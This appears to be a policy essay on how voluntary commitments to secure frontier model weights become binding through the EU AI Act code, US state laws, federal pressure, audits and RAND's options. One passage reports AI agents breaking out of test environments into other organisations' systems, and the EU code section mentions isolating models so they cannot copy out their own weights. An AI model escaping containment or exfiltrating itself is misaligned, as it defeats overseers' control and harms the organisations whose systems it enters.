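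People outside Anthropic learned in May 2025 that it had decided not to defend its model weights against some of its own staff. Few would have known if the company had not published the old and new wording of its promise and the date of the change. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". External assessors can test a company against its published promises, and the more exactly the company has described the attackers it means to stop, the harder it is for the company to dispute a bad result.

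## How non-binding norms gain force through law, contracts and audits

A voluntary text on model weights becomes binding when someone with power over developers requires what it recommends. Legislators can give the text a role in a law, or require companies to follow the policies they publish. Officials can require it under powers they already have, and customers can write it into contracts. Since 2025 legislators and officials have both used these methods to put pressure on frontier developers, but hardly any of the resulting rules specify how strongly weights must be protected.

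### A voluntary code under a binding law

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not specify what counts as adequate, so a voluntary code of practice fills in the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 contributors, including companies, academics and campaigners, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They started in October 2024 and wrote three drafts before the final version of July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The safety and security chapter applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which came from 5 to 15 companies worldwide.

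Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it can use this to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that the code is adequate for this purpose. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

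For weights, each signatory first sets a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers it means to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. The company then has to adopt a list of measures or find others that achieve the same objectives. Among other things, it must:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights
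- encrypt the weights, and decrypt them only into temporary memory
- check at least every six months who is authorised to reach them
- run background checks on people who might be able to read or alter them
- isolate its models so that they cannot copy their own weights out

A signatory reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on these models. The signatory must justify any substitute measures and explain how far its security aligns with outside guidance. Samwald and colleagues give RAND's 2024 report as an example of such guidance. RAND's levels therefore have a small role in European enforcement, although no European law makes them mandatory.

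Each company still chooses its own security goal, a weakness the code shares with the Seoul commitments. But a company can't easily leave out foreign intelligence services when it has said publicly that they are after its models. Leaving out insiders is harder still. Two months before the code appeared, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 standard so that it no longer covered attacks by employees with access to the weights. Anthropic then signed the code. It may be able to reconcile the two, for example by covering other insiders, but it now has to explain its choice to a regulator.

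The security commitment does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning, like RAND's, is that guarding a model does little to protect the public if anyone can download a better one. A closed model that equals the best open one is still covered. Each strong open release widens the exemption, and the wording gives no method for comparing a model that is better at biology with one that is better at hacking. A developer could exploit this ambiguity to exempt a model that is dangerous in one respect because an open model beats it in most others.

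The code also affects when developers share weights. Signatories' safeguards must be robust against fine-tuning, taking into account how the company plans to release the model. One suggested measure is to withhold the weights at first. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. For an open-weight model, that justification can't rest on refusals that users can train away. Tse and colleagues recommend something similar, but under the code a regulator sees the reasoning.

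The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. None of the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models is on the list. The Act binds all these companies if they offer covered models in Europe, but those that have not signed the code have made no promise about how they will comply.

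### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not penalise anyone for breaking the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) sets out. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. In serious cases the office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply have until August 2027 to comply.

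The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). This is a large change from the voluntary period, when 11 of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored had published nothing that earned a point on weight security. A company that ignores a first request can expect a second, and a fine if it ignores that too. The answers are confidential, so the public may learn little from them, but they go to a regulator that can penalise bad ones.

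Since then, the office has turned to a different problem. During the summer, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. In early November, Virkkunen said that the Commission had sent both companies further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies had reported incidents but sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. A duty to report weight thefts would have the same limitation, because a company can't report a theft it hasn't noticed.

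Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps within the month. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Penalties would also have political consequences. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI thinks the first three to six months of enforcement will set the tone for years. Four months into enforcement, nobody outside the Commission knows whether it considers any developer's weight security inadequate.

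### Laws that hold companies to their own policies

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it.

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Outside audit | Deadline for reporting a critical incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Not required | 15 days |
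| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | Not required | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Every year from 2028 | 72 hours |

The three laws use almost identical language about weights. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a framework must describe in detail the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. The Illinois General Assembly used the same phrase. California did too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

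These clauses set no minimum. They gain their force from another provision, which requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. In New York, the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A developer may black out details that would help an attacker, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

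Legislators openly built on voluntary practice. In a statement published by the California State Senate, the sponsor of SB 53 said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". New York's legislators found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough.

This method gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because a company that promises SL4 and reaches only SL3 has broken the law, while one that promises "appropriate" security is almost impossible to prove in violation. The laws also allow a company to weaken its promise if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and turned SL4 into a recommendation for the industry. The timing is consistent with companies promising less once their promises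 are enforceable, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made their commitments conditional before any of these laws existed.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. In New York, the theft of weights or unauthorised access to them counts as a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model, the company would not have to tell the state unless someone was hurt or another part of the definition applied. Once a stolen model has injured someone, a report within 72 hours would do little to contain the theft. Legislators could fix this by removing the requirement of death or injury.

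The laws require disclosure when developers share weights, but they do not restrict release. New York's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for copying, so a large developer that publishes weights must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases the weights. It may still release the model even if the summary suggests the model is dangerous.

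Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, as the technology supplier Carahsoft explains in its guide to the law. Because the audit covers compliance with the developer's framework, a developer could pass by following a weak one. Illinois encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practices in what they disclose but does not require it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

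Even so, the audit probably matters more than the fines. In the earlier compliance model, the firm complied once the chance of detection reached 20%. A $3 million fine lowers that threshold only to 19.7%, but an audit could raise the chance of detection above 20% without any fine, provided that the firm's framework promised the security measures. European fines can be much larger, with a maximum of $300 million for a firm with $10 billion in annual sales. If the firm expected to pay all of that, the threshold would fall to 8%.

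### Pressure without published rules

The US federal government has affected developers' behaviour without setting any public standard. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, created a review in which companies may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it. The order calls the review voluntary and, as Liu notes, rules out mandatory licensing. A group led by the National Security Agency was to work out the details, and the White House has said it will not publish them.

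That same month the government used an export control order against Anthropic, whose frontier models were unavailable for 19 days. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the effect on universities, health systems and banks, which discovered without warning that a government decision could cut off their access to a supplier. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to about 100 organisations, selected using unpublished criteria, for two weeks before releasing it more widely. De Mooy thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would harm them more than complying.

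These measures changed companies' behavior within weeks, which no voluntary norm on weights has clearly done. But a developer can't prepare to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the review covers weight security. De Mooy wants the government to publish what triggers a review, how long it can last and how a developer can appeal, while keeping the tests secret. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with public thresholds for things such as encryption key length.

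A Semafor columnist defends the secrecy by arguing that there is little to hide yet. In the columnist's view, nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and the review mainly gives the government advance notice of new capabilities, some of which it may want to use. This may well be true, but then the arrangement should be called an intelligence briefing, and the argument doesn't explain why a company should lose 19 days of sales under criteria the public can't read.

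In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Among other things, the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. It exempted open-weight models, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, much as the European code later did. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

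The withdrawn 2025 rule let a company work out in advance whether it needed a licence. Its flaws were that training computation is a rough guide to danger and that a developer could avoid the licence by releasing the weights publicly. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the rule was high in both obligation and precision, while the 2026 order against Anthropic imposed an obligation without a published standard. Officials who want freedom of action will prefer orders of that kind, but companies need precise rules to plan a two-year security programme.

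Informal pressure can also undermine other norms. Britain's AISI had usually tested leading models before release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. If the report is right, a private request was enough to override a voluntary practice, and fewer independent experts saw the models before release.

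### Buyers, insurers and outside evaluators

A norm can also become a condition of doing business. Liu gives the best American precedent, the cybersecurity framework that NIST published in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2016, officials reorganised the yearly audits of federal agencies around its categories. In 2017, a presidential order and a budget office memo gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying it, and agencies that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Contractors adopted the framework because their customers were now using it. Several states, including Ohio and Utah, then gave organisations a defence against data breach lawsuits if their security matched a recognised standard.

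The framework is still voluntary for most private companies, but it spread because the government applied it to agencies and suppliers it already controlled. Liu argues that the Obama administration's privacy principles failed partly because the government lacked that control, since it did not fund Google's IT budget and was not Facebook's customer. The government does buy a lot of AI, so an agency could require a supplier of frontier models to show that it meets RAND's SL3. A state could also offer a legal defence to developers that show the same. This defence is attractive because it would cost the state almost nothing, but it would need careful drafting, since a certificate based on a poor test would protect careless companies in court.

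Insurance is a less promising way to give these norms force for now. A developer's insurer would need something like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' reviews of nuclear plants, so a trustworthy certificate probably has to come first.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made pledges about embedded evaluators. Amodei proposed giving these evaluators ongoing access, which suits weight security better than an annual visit. An embedded evaluator could count the people who can open the weights file, check whether two-person approvals really involve two people, and notice when a rushed launch leads staff to skip a step. The evaluator could do all this without reading the weights. Embedding evaluators would give more people inside knowledge of the company's defences, however, so evaluators would need the same screening as staff.

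Like other voluntary commitments, the pledges are weak because the company decides how long they last and what the evaluators may publish. State law offers a partial remedy. New York requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A company that wrote its pledge into that description would have to keep the pledge or publicly justify changing it. Checking whether the pledges appear in the frameworks that companies publish under state law is a first step in judging how serious the pledges are.

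### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues compared four ways of organising security rules for frontier developers. The table gives their ratings but rewords the last column, which originally showed how well each option minimises the burden on industry.

| Option | Who would run it | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | High | High | Heavy |
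| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration, which manages federal purchasing | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | An industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Low | Low | Light |

Under government-enforced standards, Congress would make security mandatory for every developer of high-risk models. Officials could inspect sites, attempt break-ins and suspend a company's operations. Mitch and colleagues think this option is the most likely to protect weights from nation-states.

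Authorisation for federal use would extend FedRAMP, the existing programme for cloud services, and would reach only companies that want government business. Developers might not seek authorisation if the requirements were too strict, and FedRAMP's history of delays is also a concern. A certification scheme would publish a register of companies that had passed an outside audit and would remove those that fell short. Companies might follow rules more carefully if they had helped to write them, but the rules would probably be more lenient. With self-regulation, the government would help by sharing intelligence, testing companies' defences and vetting their staff.

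Nobody has tested any of the options on AI developers, but the order of the ratings seems right, because a scheme that companies can leave at will would probably not secure weights better than one they cannot leave.

The four options can also be combined. Even a company under the strictest mandate would need the government's help with vetting and intelligence to withstand attacks by a leading nation-state. A federal buyer could accept an industry certificate, which would save the government from building its own inspectorate and give companies a reason to join the certification scheme. The state laws already mix the options. They have the legal force of the first but let companies choose their own security practices, as the last would. Illinois adds an audit like the one in the certification scheme. However, no American law in force sets a minimum level of security.

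### Groundwork or delay

Liu compares soft law to a sandcastle that can become a skyscraper. Voluntary frameworks let officials and companies try out ideas while a technology is changing, and legislators can then adopt what works. The opposing view is that a voluntary promise makes a problem look solved, so legislators turn to other issues.

The recent history of frontier AI offers some good evidence for the first view. SB 53 came 26 months after the White House commitments, while the American power grid took decades to go from voluntary to mandatory standards. Without the companies' frameworks, legislators in three states would have had no common practice to write into law, and they would probably not have agreed so quickly on nearly the same text. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis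 for a de facto national standard. It is easier for a company to endorse a law that resembles what it already does.

That resemblance also supports the critics. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have imposed security requirements on developers directly. SB 53 passed a year later and mostly required companies to publish and follow their own policies. The voluntary norm may have made a law possible, or it may have given legislators an easier alternative to a better law. California alone can't show which, because there is no way to know what it would have passed without the voluntary commitments. The critics' case is stronger at the federal level, where three years of voluntary commitments have produced only more commitments and a secret review that companies can choose to join.

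Legislators seem to have adopted the parts of the norm that companies were already following, where a law changes behaviour least. The duty to have a policy became law quickly because most large developers already had one and lost little by agreeing. A duty to reach a particular level of protection would cost them far more, and meeting one is still voluntary more than two years after RAND defined the levels.

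The EU first passed a binding duty to secure models and then asked experts to spell it out in a code, so the code could not serve as a reason to delay the law. The drafters could leave much to companies' judgement because a regulator would see the results. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the drafting group, had earlier co-written a recommendation to start with principles if regulators monitor compliance closely, and the code largely follows that advice. Whether the monitoring is close enough will depend on how the AI Office uses the information it now holds.
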